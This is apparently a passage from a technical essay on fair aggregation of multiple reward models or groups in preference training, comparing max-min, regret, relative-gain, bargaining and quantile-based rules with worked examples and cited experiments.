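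*A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis, 2025) argues for regret on these grounds in a different setting, where an agent has to cooperate with partners it has never met. Each possible set of partners is a scenario, which corresponds to a group here. The paper treats training as a game in which an imaginary opponent picks the scenarios. If the opponent tries to minimize the agent's score, it can keep choosing scenarios where every policy does terribly, and the agent learns nothing. An opponent that tries to maximize regret has no reason to choose those scenarios, because a policy that does as well as possible has no regret, however low its score.

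They then set this problem aside for worst-case score by assuming that in every scenario at least two policies get different scores. This rules out scenarios where all policies score the same, but not those where they score nearly the same. The third group above satisfies the assumption and still determines the whole result.

The experiments show the difference most clearly in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where two players choose three times whether to cooperate or defect. Each round, mutual cooperation gives each player 4 points and mutual defection gives each 1. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 5, and the cooperator gets 0. Against a partner who always defects, no policy can earn more than 3 points in total. The policy trained for the worst-case score reached that maximum by learning to defect, but it rarely met cooperative partners in training and did not learn how to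 respond to them. The policy trained for worst-case regret scored 0.74 points lower against the worst partner, but its largest regret was 3.79 rather than 9.00.

The other task was a cooking game in which two players deliver soup for 20 points a dish.

| Task and partners | Trained for | Average score | Lowest score | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma, training partners | Worst-case score | 7.69 | 3.00 | 9.00 |
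| | Worst-case regret | 8.23 | 2.26 | 3.79 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, new partners | Worst-case score | 8.34 | 3.00 | 9.00 |
| | Worst-case regret | 7.96 | 2.78 | 4.35 |
| Cooking, new partners | Worst-case score | 195.7 | 66.0 | 266.4 |
| | Worst-case regret | 172.2 | 65.1 | 248.2 |
| Cooking, benchmark partners | Worst-case score | 273.8 | 224.9 | 118.0 |
| | Worst-case regret | 206.8 | 148.7 | 187.1 |

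In the cooking game, training for the worst-case score did better on almost every measure, including the largest regret with the benchmark partners. One explanation from Villin and colleagues is that their estimates of the best achievable scores were too rough. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they could compute those scores exactly, and the regret results matched the theory.

### Worst-group training and unavoidable loss

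The same problem arises in group distributionally robust optimization, a method for training a model that does well on every labelled part of its data. As Lokhande, Sohn and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels*, set it out, the objective is

min over models of [max over groups g of the average loss on g]

Some papers link max-min aggregation to Rawls. The usual algorithm gives each group a weight. At each step, it multiplies each weight by e^(η × the group's loss), where η is small, rescales the weights to add up to 1, and trains the model on the weighted loss.

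However, these weights accumulate the unavoidable losses described earlier, which are 0.67 for a group that chooses A over B 60% of the time and 0.10 for one that chooses A 98% of the time. With η = 0.01, the ratio between the two groups' weights grows by a factor of more than 300 over a thousand steps, even if the model predicts both groups perfectly.

This matters when one prediction has to serve both groups. Let q be the model's probability that A wins. The 60% group's loss is lowest at q = 0.6, and even there it is higher than the other group's loss, so the worst-group rule chooses q = 0.6. This treats the 98% group's near-unanimous preference as a mild one and leaves that group with a loss of 0.52, which is 0.42 above its minimum.

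An excess-loss correction subtracts each group's minimum loss before comparing groups. This is regret computed from losses instead of scores. The two groups' excess losses are equal at q ≈ 0.82, where each is 0.13. Alekh Agarwal and Tong Zhang studied this kind of objective in 2022 under the name minimax regret optimization. The correction removes the advantage of noisy groups, but it still measures how well the model predicts a group's choices, which is a poor indicator of how much those choices matter to the group.

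Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, apply worst-group training to language models without subtracting a minimum. Their starting point is direct preference optimization, which skips the reward model and fits the policy straight to the comparisons. In place of r(A) − r(B), it uses

β·[log(π(A)/π_ref(A)) − log(π(B)/π_ref(B))]

The algorithm samples a comparison, raises the weight of its group according to the loss, and updates the policy with that weight. It also corrects for group size, so that small groups aren't disadvantaged just because they appear less often.

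In simulations with two groups and 300 comparisons, the method had a lower worst-group loss than ordinary training. When the groups differed in preferences as well as size, it also clearly beat a baseline that corrected only for size. The researchers also reported the largest "reward error", a regret equal to the best possible true reward minus the true reward of the response the model ranked highest. Like Chakraborty and colleagues in MaxMin-RLHF, they trained on one quantity and measured harm with another.

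The test on real data used Gemma 2B and survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, with 309 to 712 questions per country. It used a squared error loss instead of the Bradley–Terry loss. Over five runs, the method lowered the loss and raised the accuracy for the worst-off country, and narrowed the gap between the best and worst countries. The algorithm gave more weight to the two countries that were behind from the start.

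That experiment could not reveal the unavoidable-loss problem because its labels always marked a country's most popular answer as the winner. The labels therefore contained no disagreement, and every country's loss could in principle reach zero. A high loss meant that the model had more to learn, which might not be true with raw comparisons from people who disagree.

The prompts also named the country, so the policy could answer differently for each one. Ramesh and colleagues prove that giving each group its own best policy then solves the max-min problem with a KL penalty. This leaves no conflict between groups for the max-min rule to resolve, and changing reward offsets or scales can't make the policy favor one group over another. A company that doesn't know which group a user belongs to can't use this solution.

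Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, limit how far the group weights can move from the groups' shares of the training data. With a limit of 0.2, a group with 10% of the data can get at most 30% of the weight. This stops a noisy group from taking all the weight, although its weight would still rise to the limit. Ramesh and colleagues suggest blending the worst-group loss with the average loss, which has a similar effect.

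### Regret and bargaining in theory

Statisticians faced the same choice between scores and regrets around 1950. Abraham Wald judged an action by its worst result over the possible states of the world, and Leonard Savage proposed judging it by its largest regret. In max-min training, policies correspond to actions and groups correspond to states.

In *Games Against Nature* (1954), John Milnor compared such rules by the axioms they satisfy. One axiom requires that adding a constant to every entry in a column not change the ranking of the rows, which is equivalent to requiring that a reward model's offset not matter. Max-min violates this axiom, but minimax regret satisfies it because the constant shifts the column's best entry by the same amount as all the others, leaving regrets unchanged.

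Two more of Milnor's axioms show what minimax regret gives up. Adding a row must not change how the existing rows rank against each other, and duplicating a column must not change the ranking. For a developer, a duplicated column would be a group that someone has split into two groups with identical preferences. Max-min satisfies both axioms, but its ranking can change when a constant is added to a column. Minimax regret ignores duplicated columns and added constants, but its ranking can change when a row is added. The sum rule ignores added rows and constants, but it counts a duplicated group twice.

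Bargaining theory has its own versions of gain and relative gain. In a bargaining problem, several parties can reach any outcome in a given set if they agree, and they get a fixed fallback, the disagreement point, if they don't. Ehud Kalai's egalitarian solution (1977) gives all parties the largest possible equal gain over the disagreement point, which requires measuring their gains in a common unit. If we take the starting policy as the disagreement point, this solution is the same as max-min on gains whenever no group could gain more than this equal amount without another gaining less.

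Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky had proposed a solution without that requirement in 1975. It gives every party the same fraction of its largest possible gain, which is max-min on relative gains. Changing one party's scale or offset doesn't change the agreement. Nash's product rule is another alternative. In measuring a party's largest gain, Kalai and Smorodinsky count only outcomes that leave everyone at or above the disagreement point, so a policy that greatly benefits one group by pushing another below that point doesn't raise the first group's maximum.

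With three or more parties, requiring equal fractions can waste some of a party's gain. Suppose the parties can mix two outcomes worth (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), and the fallback is zero for everyone. Each party's best is 1, and an even mixture gives them 0.5, 0.5 and 1. Equalizing the fractions would mean discarding half of the third party's gain. Haruo Imai's leximin version (1983) keeps (0.5, 0.5, 1) because it raises the lowest fraction, then the second lowest, and so on. A leximin version of regret likewise compares the largest regrets, then the next largest.

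Relative egalitarianism applies the same idea to ranking options, with each person's worst option scored 0 and best scored 1. Yves Sprumont derived its leximin version from a set of axioms in *On Relative Egalitarianism* (2013). The rule violates Arrow's independence condition but satisfies a weaker one: a new option can't change how the old ones compare if everyone places it between their existing worst and best. Minimax regret satisfies a similar condition, which requires only that the new option is nobody's new best.

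### An option that nobody picks

Options that do set a new best score for a group cause the trouble. Suppose policy x has scores (6, 4), policy y has scores (4, 5), and the reference point is zero. The groups' best scores are 6 and 5. Under x, group 1 gets all of its best score and group 2 gets 4/5 of its own. Under y, group 1 gets 2/3 of its best score and group 2 gets all of its own. The lowest fraction is 4/5 under x and 2/3 under y, so the relative rule picks x.

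Now add a third policy z, with scores (0, 10). Group 2's best score is now 10.

| Policy | Scores | Lowest relative gain without z | Lowest relative gain with z | Largest regret without z | Largest regret with z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | (6, 4) | 0.80 | 0.40 | 1 | 6 |
| y | (4, 5) | 0.67 | 0.50 | 2 | 5 |
| z | (0, 10) | – | 0 | – | 6 |

Both rules switch from x to y, although neither picks z and nobody's view of x or y has changed. Leximin on the raw scores picks x in both cases, because x and y tie at a lowest score of 4 and x's next lowest score is 6, compared with 5 for y.

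Training can usually mix policies, and then z does get used. Without z, the relative rule mixes x and y, and the groups score 5.25 and 4.38. With z, it mixes x and z, and the scores become 3.75 and 6.25. Adding an option that group 2 likes lowers group 1's score by 1.5 points. Under Kalai's egalitarian solution, new options never make anyone worse off. Here, it gives both groups 4.67 without z and 5 with it. But this benefit depends on a common unit, which separately trained reward models don't have.

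The policies available in training depend on the reference model, the strength of the KL penalty and how long the developer trains. A stronger base model might be able to write something one group loves that the old model could not, and that group would then count as worse off under every existing policy. A developer could also change the result, deliberately or not, by loosening the KL penalty.

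Defenders of these rules reply that how well a policy treats a group depends partly on what the group could have had. When researchers find a treatment for a disease, patients with the disease are no sicker than before, but they have a stronger claim on doctors. Kitagawa, Lee and Qiu (2026) take this view of public policy in *Leave No One Undermined*. They describe regret as a measure of how far a policy falls short of each group's best potential, and they want planners to care about how unequally those shortfalls are spread.

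Kitagawa and colleagues open with a German mentoring programme for disadvantaged adolescents, which improved job prospects for those from the poorest backgrounds and worsened them for the others. A planner who can't use family background to decide who gets a mentor is like a developer with one model for everyone. Kitagawa and colleagues minimize the average of regret raised to a power α. At α = 1, it is best to take everybody, which gives regrets of 0 for the poorest and 0.22 for the rest. At α = 2, it is best to take 88%, with regrets of 0.08 and 0.19, and at α = 3, it is best to take 82%, with regrets of 0.12 and 0.18. Larger powers put more weight on the group with the larger regret and approach minimax regret, which on these figures would mean taking about three quarters and leaving both groups with a regret of about 0.17.

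I find the reply persuasive in this case, partly because the planner measures everyone's job prospects on the same index. A regret of 0.17 means the same for both groups, and the planner can see the levels as well as the regrets. Reward models, however, provide neither a common scale for regrets nor information about levels.

### The cost and error of finding each group's best policy

Regret and relative gain both require Vᵢ*, the best score any policy could reach for group i. The direct way to find it is to train a separate policy on each group's reward model, so ten groups take ten extra training runs. In the cooking game, Villin and colleagues trained each scenario's best response for 10 million steps and the policy itself for at most 40 million. There were eleven scenarios, one for each of ten partners and one where the agent plays with a copy of itself, so the reference points took 110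 million steps.

With a KL penalty, a developer can avoid these runs. The best policy for group i on one prompt is πᵢ* = π_ref·e^(rᵢ/β)/Zᵢ, where Zᵢ is the sum of π_ref(y)·e^(rᵢ(y)/β) over all responses y. Using this formula to replace rᵢ in the penalized objective, as Ramesh and colleagues do in one of their proofs, gives

Vᵢ(π) − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β·log Zᵢ − β·KL(π ‖ πᵢ*)

The last term is zero when π is the group's own best policy, πᵢ*, so β·log Zᵢ is the highest value the group can reach. The group's regret is therefore β·KL(π ‖ πᵢ*), which measures how far the deployed policy is from the group's best policy.

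In the two-response example with a = 4, β = 1 and a reference model that gives A half the time, group 1's own best policy gives A 73% of the time and group 2's gives it 2% of the time. The two groups' regrets are equal when the policy gives A about 26% of the time. Max-min on the raw scores with no offset produced group 1's own best policy.

MaxMin-RLHF would need only a small change to measure each group against its own reference point. The algorithm would update the policy for the group with the largest β·log Zᵢ − Vᵢ(π), averaged over prompts, instead of the group with the lowest Vᵢ(π). The KL penalty is the same for every group, so it doesn't affect the comparison. The algorithm would then minimize the largest alignment gap, the quantity used in its theory. Chakraborty and colleagues did not train this version.

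Zᵢ is hard to estimate. A developer can sample responses from the reference model and average e^(rᵢ/β), but a few rare responses with high scores can dominate the average. If the reference model gives the better of two responses 10% of the time, and that response scores 2 points higher, the best value with β = 1 is 0.49 above the worse response's score. About 19% of samples of 16 responses don't contain the better one and give an estimate equal to the worse response's score. The problem is worse when β is smaller or when the reference model rarely writes a group's favourite responses, and such a group would look better served than it is.

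Training a separate policy can also underestimate a group's best achievable reward, and therefore its regret. In the first example, if the training run for group 2 stopped early and reached only 0.4 instead of 1.0, the group's regret under B would appear to be 0.2 instead of 0.8, and the regret rule would pick B instead of C.

Errors in the reward models have the opposite effect. A policy trained hard on one reward model tends to exploit its mistakes, which inflates the best score. If group 1's separate policy reached 2.5 in this way, the group's largest gain would appear to be 1.5 instead of 0.5. The lowest relative gains would then be 0.25 for A, 0.2 for B and 0.07 for C, so the relative rule would switch from B to A, which is group 1's favourite.

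Even errors without a consistent direction can distort regrets more than scores. If each average score could be wrong by up to e, a regret could be wrong by up to 2e, because it is the difference between two average scores. Villin and colleagues prove guarantees for unfamiliar partners in which the bound for regret is likewise twice as loose as the bound for scores.

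## Worst-off by rank or quantile

Regret and relative gain both require estimating the best score any policy could reach for each group. A developer can avoid this by using only each reward model's ranking of the options. Strictly increasing transformations of a model's scores don't change its ranking, so offsets and scales have no effect.

### The lowest rank

In a specified set of responses to one prompt, a response's rank under a reward model is the number of responses, including itself, whose scores are no higher than its own. The rank-based minimum picks the response whose lowest rank across the reward models is highest. Dividing a rank by the size of the set gives a quantile score.

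| Response | Model 1's score | Model 2's score | Lowest score | Model 1's rank | Model 2's rank | Lowest rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −9 | 0.2 | −9 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | −5 | 0.9 | −5 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | −2 | 0.6 | −2 | 3 | 3 | **3** |
| 4 | −1 | 0.1 | **−1** | 4 | 1 | 1 |

Every score from model 1 is lower than every score from model 2, so model 1 always sets the minimum. Max-min on the raw scores therefore picks response 4, model 1's favourite, even though model 2 ranks it last. Max-min on ranks picks response 3, which both models rank second.

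Now suppose the developer samples two more responses, which score −10 and −10.5 with model 1 and 0.7 and 0.8 with model 2.

| Response | Model 1's score | Model 2's score | Model 1's rank | Model 2's rank | Lowest rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −9 | 0.2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | −5 | 0.9 | 4 | 6 | **4** |
| 3 | −2 | 0.6 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | −1 | 0.1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | −10 | 0.7 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 6 | −10.5 | 0.8 | 1 | 5 | 1 |

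The choice moves from response 3 to response 2, although no score has changed and the rule picks neither of the new responses. Model 1 puts the new responses at the bottom, which raises the rank of all four old responses by two. Model 2 puts them between responses 3 and 2, so only response 2 moves up. Max-min on the raw scores still picks response 4.

Relative gain can also change when new options appear, but only if one of them sets a new best or worst score for some model. Ranks can change even when the best and worst scores stay the same. If the new responses had scored −8.9 and −8.8 with model 1, neither model's range would have changed, and max-min over relative gain would have chosen response 3 both before and after they were added. Max-min over ranks would still have switched to response 2.

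The outcome can also change if a sampler happens to produce several versions of one answer. If only response 5 is added, responses 2 and 3 tie at a lowest rank of 3. Also adding response 6, which could be a light rewording of response 5, breaks the tie. Like the Borda count, the rule violates Arrow's independence condition.

### Quantiles over all policies

In *Policy Aggregation*, Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) rank whole policies rather than single responses. In their setting, several people share a Markov decision process, a standard model of repeated decisions in which each action affects the situation, or state, that comes next. Each person has their own reward function, and nobody can learn its scale or offset by watching how the person acts, so Alamdari and colleagues want a rule that depends on neither.

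In theory, we could list every policy and let each person rank the list. But a problem with 243 states and 6 actions has 6²⁴³ policies, or about 10¹⁸⁹, even if we count only those that always take the same action in a given state. They use volume instead. Any policy, including one that acts at random, has a list of frequencies that records how often it takes each action in each state. Together, the possible lists form a many-sided solid, and a person's quantile score for a policy is a share of its volume:

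Fᵢ(π) = volume of the policies π′ with Vᵢ(π′) ≤ Vᵢ(π), divided by the volume of all policies

As before, Vᵢ(π) is person i's average reward under policy π. The quantile score of π for person i is the probability that a policy drawn uniformly at random from the solid would give that person no more average reward than π does. Under the max-quantile rule, the developer picks the policy whose lowest quantile score across people is highest.

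In the two-response example, a policy is just the probability p of giving response A, so we can draw policies p′ evenly between 0 and 1. Model 1 scores p′ no higher than p when p′ ≤ p, which gives a quantile score of p. For model 2, the condition is

a(1 − p′) + b ≤ a(1 − p) + b

Subtracting b and dividing by a leaves p′ ≥ p, so the quantile score is 1 − p. The two scores are equal at p = 0.5 for every a and b, whereas raw max-min could give any p from 0 to 1. With quantile scores, a group also can't gain by answering carelessly to shrink its scores, although Alamdari and colleagues expect that people could still gain by misreporting their order of preference.

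### Why everyone can reach the 1/e quantile

Alamdari and colleagues prove that some policy always gives everyone a quantile score of at least 1/e, or about 37%, however many people there are and whatever they want. The proof uses Grünbaum's inequality, a geometric result that any plane through the centre of mass of a convex solid leaves at least 1/e of the volume on each side.

A person's average reward is a weighted sum of the frequencies, so the policies that are equally good for that person lie on a plane through the solid. For each person, the plane through the centre of mass has at least 1/e of the solid's volume on its worse side, so that person prefers the policy at the centre of mass to at least 1/e of the policies by volume. The number of people doesn't matter because the same policy has this property for all of them.

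With ℓ combinations of state and action, the exact bound is ((ℓ − 1)/ℓ)^(ℓ−1). That is 50% for two responses to a single prompt, 44% for three and 39% for ten. The paper's argument that this bound can't be improved seems to have a mistake. Its example uses people who each have a different favourite option, but with three options, an even mixture would then give everybody a quantile score of 5/9 under the paper's definition, which is above the bound of 4/9. The bound is exact if each person instead wants to avoid a different option, because the even mixture then gives everyone 4/9 and any other mixture gives somebody less.

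For comparison, the paper also adapts an older rule, the proportional veto core, under which x% of people can together block x% of the policies. In a group of ten, one person can block only a tenth of the policies, so the rule guarantees each person roughly the 10% quantile.

The policy at the centre of mass ignores what people want, and in many problems a much better one exists. The algorithm finds it by binary search:

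1. Guess a quantile q.
2. For each person, find the average reward that matches q.
3. Check whether any policy gives everyone at least their own required reward. This is a linear program, a type of problem that computers solve quickly.
4. Raise q if such a policy exists, lower it if not, and repeat.

In the two-response example, q = 0.75 requires both p ≥ 0.75 and 1 − p ≥ 0.75, which is impossible. At q = 0.5, p = 0.5 meets both conditions. Each step halves the interval containing q, so ten steps determine q to within 0.001.

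Many policies may reach the best q. Alamdari and colleagues suggest picking the one with the highest total reward, which avoids waste but makes the choice depend on the reward scales again. They can first rescale each person's rewards to run from 0 to 1, which makes this last step relative utilitarianism. Computing the volumes is harder than solving the linear program, and in practice they estimate them by sampling.

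### The warehouse experiment

Alamdari and colleagues tested the rule in a simulation of an inspector who monitors five warehouses. Each warehouse is normal, at risk or having an incident, so there are 3⁵ = 243 possible states. At each step the inspector can visit one warehouse, which returns it to normal, or do nothing. Unvisited warehouses deteriorate with probabilities between 50% and 80%.

Each simulated person cares about some of the warehouses and loses 100 to 250 points for an incident in one of them. The researchers multiply these penalties by a personal scale, drawn at random between 0.25 and the number of people. With five people, one person's penalties can be 20 times another's, and with ten they can be 40 times. All the rewards are zero or negative, so a large scale makes a person look worse off.

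The experiments compare six rules in two set-ups, averaging over ten random instances. In one set-up, five people care about one warehouse each, and in the other, ten people care about random subsets. The egalitarian rule is leximin on the raw rewards. Under the approval rules, each person approves any policy above their own 80% or 90% quantile, and the policy with the most approvals wins. The Gini index measures inequality and is 0 when everyone does equally well. Nash welfare here is the geometric mean, so higher is better.

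| Rule | Gini, 5 people | Nash welfare, 5 people | Gini, 10 people | Nash welfare, 10 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | 0.286 | 0.221 | 0.213 | 0.466 |
| Sum | 0.439 | 0.050 | 0.202 | 0.574 |
| Approval at 80% | 0.123 | 0.519 | 0.135 | 0.674 |
| Approval at 90% | 0.079 | 0.529 | 0.126 | 0.675 |
| Borda count | 0.023 | 0.536 | 0.103 | 0.680 |
| Max-quantile | 0.019 | 0.536 | 0.063 | 0.647 |

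With five people, leximin, a rule meant to protect the worst-off, produced about 15 times as much inequality as max-quantile. With ten people, it produced slightly more inequality than the plain sum. This is probably because it kept protecting whoever had drawn the largest scale.

However, both metrics favour scale-free rules, because the researchers computed them after rescaling each person's rewards so that the worst policy for that person scores 0 and the best scores 1. This treats the personal scales as meaningless, which is reasonable for numbers drawn at random. If a person with five times the penalty really did lose five times as much, leximin would be right to protect that person's warehouse, but it would get a worse Gini index for doing so.

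The comparison also omits the most obvious competitor, leximin on the rescaled rewards. That rule maximizes the worst-off person's score on the same rescaled rewards used for evaluation, so it might well have matched max-quantile. The experiment therefore shows that removing the scales matters in this setting, but not that quantiles remove them better than relative gain does.

Estimating the quantiles took 500,000 random policies and up to two hours per instance on 20 parallel processes. Alamdari and colleagues say that problems with more than thousands of people, states or actions need better algorithms. Language models are far beyond that size, and sampling policies uniformly would not make sense for them anyway, because almost every possible string of words is gibberish and almost every sampled policy would write gibberish. Any fluent policy would then have a quantile score near 1 with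 every group, so the scores would be of little use for identifying which group it served worst.

### Quantiles under the starting model

For language models, researchers compare responses with those of a reference model instead. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, define the score of a response y to a prompt x as

q(x, y) = share of the reference model's responses to x that score no higher than y

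Adding a different constant to each prompt's scores doesn't change a response's quantile, because the response is compared only with others to the same prompt. If ties are rare, the quantiles of the reference model's responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the original scores looked like. Half of the responses are below the median, a tenth are below the 10% quantile, and so on.

In *InfAlign*, Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2024) use nearly the same quantity, but count a tie as half a win. They call it the calibrated reward, and its average over a policy's responses is the policy's win rate against the reference model. Training on it with a KL penalty therefore maximizes the win rate minus the penalty. They report that calibration also reduces reward hacking, in which a policy exploits a reward model's mistakes, plausibly because no score, however high, can count for more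 than 1.

Both papers use one reward model at a time. To extend the method to several groups, a developer could train the policy to raise the lowest group's average quantile score, which amounts to maximizing the lowest win rate. Training would then target the kind of measure Chakraborty and colleagues used to evaluate MaxMin-RLHF, except that each group's own reward model would determine which response wins.

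Quantile scores also make regret easier to compute, because regret with a KL penalty depends on Zᵢ, the average of e^(rᵢ/β) over the reference model's responses. Matrenok and colleagues calculate that estimating Zᵢ reasonably well would take about 10⁴⁰ samples if the scores followed a standard normal distribution and β were 0.1. With quantile scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, no estimate is necessary:

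Z = ∫₀¹ e^(u/β) du = β·(e^(1/β) − 1)

Matrenok and colleagues needed this formula to train a policy directly on stored, scored responses. It also implies that max-min and minimax regret pick the same policy. Z is the same for every prompt and group, so every group has the same best value, β·log Z (about 0.77 at β = 0.1), and the group with the lowest penalized score always has the largest regret.

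Quantile scoring assumes that the reference model serves all groups equally well, because its average quantile score is 0.5 with every group. Suppose two groups rank all responses in opposite orders. A response at quantile u for one group is at 1 − u for the other, so every policy's two averages add up to 1 and the lower one cannot exceed 0.5. With a KL penalty, max-min therefore leaves the reference model unchanged, as it did with frozen z-scores.

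Real objectives can come fairly close to this. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, measured how often a harmlessness model and a helpfulness model ranked a pair of responses in the same order. The models agreed on 26% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. For humour and helpfulness, agreement was 36% on one data set and 38% on another. With models this opposed, quantile max-min could still improve both objectives, but probably only slightly.

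### Smoothed ranks within a training batch

The win rate above counts a lead of 0.01 points as a full win. A softer version uses the probability of winning from the Bradley–Terry model, σ(r(y) − r(z)), where z is a response from the reference model. The offset still cancels, but the result depends on the scale again. In the earlier example of choice noise, two groups with equal stakes had fitted gaps of 2.0 and 0.4. Their hard win rates would both be 100%, but their soft win rates would be 88% and 60%, so the group with noisier choices would count as worse off.

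Lee and colleagues use a score of the soft kind for a related max-min problem. Their single policy reads the desired trade-off in its prompt, for example "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful." During training, an adversary chooses which trade-offs to practise and favours those that the policy currently serves worst. The adversary's update depends on the size of the rewards, so a reward model with larger numbers would dominate it. To prevent this, the adversary sees the following score for response j in a batch of n, for each objective separately:

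(1/(n − 1)) · Σ over the other responses k of σ(τ·(r_j − r_k))

At τ = 1, the paper's setting, this is the response's average Bradley–Terry probability of beating each of the others in the batch. As τ grows, it approaches the response's rank in the batch, which does not depend on the reward scale.

Lee and colleagues note that this kind of score removes each objective's level. Since σ(d) + σ(−d) = 1, the batch average is always exactly 0.5, so all objectives would tie under a rule that selects the lowest average. The adversary can still learn something because each response has its own trade-off, and the update captures which trade-offs go with relatively poor responses. The eight responses in the adversary's batch also answer different prompts, so a reward model's separate constants for each prompt don't cancel.

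Lee and colleagues used the method to train a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for dialogue and tested it on eleven trade-offs between harmlessness and helpfulness. Its weighted reward on the worst-served trade-off was 0.76, compared with 0.41 for the best competing method. On a summarization task, three of the four competing methods did better than this one on the same measure. Both tasks report it in raw reward units.

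The ranks contributed little to this result. When the researchers gave the adversary min–max normalized rewards instead, the range of trade-offs the policy could achieve hardly changed over five runs. Varying τ from 0.5 to 5 also made little difference. They conclude that smoothed ranks have the advantage that the developer doesn't need to know each reward's range in advance. The policy still trains on the raw weighted rewards, so nobody has yet compared ranks with min–max scaling as the training signal in this method.

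### How the reference set decides the outcome

In the two-response example, quantile max-min ignores a and b completely, but its choice depends on what the developer compares with.

| Reference set | Probability of A under max-min |
|---|---|
| Policies with p drawn evenly from 0 to 1 | 0.5 |
| Policies with p drawn evenly from 0 to 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Responses of a model that gives A 10% of the time | 0.1 |
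| Responses of a model that gives A 90% of the time | 0.9 |
| The current rollout batch | any |

The second row follows by the same reasoning as the first. As p goes from 0 to 0.2, model 1's quantile score rises from 0 to 1 and model 2's falls from 1 to 0, so they meet halfway. In the last row, both models' average quantile scores are the same for every policy, so all policies tie under max-min.

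None of these reference sets is neutral. Drawing policies evenly treats A and B as equally reasonable starting points, but it would give B more weight if the developer counted two wordings of B as separate responses. Using the starting model treats its existing behavior as the fair baseline, which is hard to defend if the developer chose max-min because that model served someone poorly.

### Lexicase selection

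Lexicase selection, another rule that relies on order, comes from evolutionary computation, where a program improves a population of candidate solutions by repeatedly choosing parents for the next generation. *Lexidate* (2024) describes a procedure that starts with all the candidates in a pool and goes through the test cases in random order. At each test case, it removes every candidate that doesn't have the best score in the current pool. If several remain at the end, it chooses one at random. Researchers have also used lexicase selection to learn sets of reward functions from people with conflicting preferences.

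If reward models take the place of test cases, changing one model's offset or scale can't affect the choice, because lexicase depends only on which candidate each model scores highest. Despite the similar name, it differs sharply from leximin. Learned scores almost never tie, so the first model in the random order usually determines the choice alone, however low the other models score that response. With the four responses above, lexicase picks response 2 half the time and response 4 half the time, and never picks response 3, the compromise.

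*A probabilistic and multi-objective analysis of lexicase selection and epsilon-lexicase selection* (2017) discusses epsilon-lexicase selection, a relaxed version introduced for regression, where scores are continuous. It keeps every candidate within ε of the best. Suppose ε is 1.5 for model 1 and 0.4 for model 2. If model 1 comes first, responses 3 and 4 survive, and model 2 then removes response 4. If model 2 comes first, responses 2 and 3 survive, and model 1 then removes response 2. Response 3 wins in either order. But ε is in score units, so multiplying model 1's scores by 10 while keeping its ε at 1.5 makes response 4 win again whenever model 1 comes first.

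*DALex* (2024) describes a faster method that selects nearly the same candidates as lexicase selection by picking the best one under a randomly weighted sum of errors. One setting controls how important each test case can be, and lowering it moves the method from strict lexicase towards the relaxed versions. The weighted sum depends on the scales of the errors unless developers normalize them first.

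### Low quantiles and tail averages across models

The word "quantile" can also refer to a way of aggregating scores, which doesn't normalize them. A developer with many reward models may replace the minimum with a low quantile of the models' scores, such as the second-lowest of ten, or with a tail average, such as the mean of the lowest three. This quantile is taken across reward models for one policy, not across responses or policies for one reward model.

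Suppose nine of ten reward models score every policy between 0 and 5, and the tenth has an offset that puts all its scores near −20. The minimum is then always the tenth model's score. That model has no effect on the second-lowest score, and it has a third of the weight in the average of the lowest three, however low its offset is.

If four of the ten models have offsets near −20, the limit fails. The three lowest scores always come from those four, so the other six never affect the second-lowest score or the tail average. Tail averages also depend on arbitrary scales, since stretching the scale of a model in the tail increases its influence on the average.

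Whether to ignore the lowest score depends on what the models represent. In an ensemble of noisy copies, an outlier is probably a mistake. But if each model represents a group, the lowest score may belong to the one group in ten that the policy treats badly, and ignoring it defeats the purpose of looking at the worst-off. A tail average is safer here because it still gives the lowest group some weight.

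Lee and colleagues soften a worst case in a similar way. Their adversary has to spread its weight over neighbouring trade-offs instead of putting it all on the worst one. They prove that, with two objectives and their settings, the resulting average is at most about 0.14·L above the true worst case. L measures how quickly the policy's reward changes as the trade-off changes, so it is in reward units and grows if one reward model's scores are stretched.

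### What ranks leave out

Quantile scores discard the distances between the rewards of different responses. The three responses with rewards of 0, 4 and 9 in an earlier example have quantile scores of 1/3, 2/3 and 1. A policy that alternates between the worst and the best response has an average quantile score of 2/3 and an average reward of 4.5. Always giving the middle response has the same average quantile score but a reward of 4. The two policies would still tie on average quantile score if the middle response had a reward of 8.

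Quantile scores for whole policies keep this information, because Alamdari and colleagues compute each person's average reward before ranking anything. A person who values the best response far above the middle one will rank the alternating policy higher. Comparisons between people still ignore how strongly each person prefers one response to another. In the earlier example, where two groups strongly prefer B and a third barely prefers A, drawing p evenly gives quantile scores of 1 − p for the first two groups and p for the third. Max-min then gives A half the time, as it does with relative gain. If the third group's preference is mostly noise in the training data, half of the policy's answers depend on that noise. Treating near-equal scores as ties would help, but a developer would have to choose a threshold, and the reward models have no common unit in which to set one.

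Rare disasters nearly vanish too. Suppose a policy gives lethal advice in 1% of its answers, and the safety model ranks these answers below 99.9% of the reference responses. The other answers are at the median. The average quantile score for safety is

0.99 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.495

If a group slightly dislikes the policy's tone, so that all the policy's answers are at the 0.49 quantile for that group, max-min will push the policy to fix the tone first. Z-scores within a batch have the opposite fault of greatly exaggerating rare failures.

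Matrenok and colleagues let a developer apply any function to the quantile score. With the logarithm, the average is about −0.76 for safety and −0.71 for tone, so safety is lower. The choice of function reflects a judgement about how much the bottom of the scale matters, and the same function applies to every group. The logarithm slightly reduced performance in Matrenok and colleagues' preliminary experiments, but they used one reward model and did not examine rare failures.

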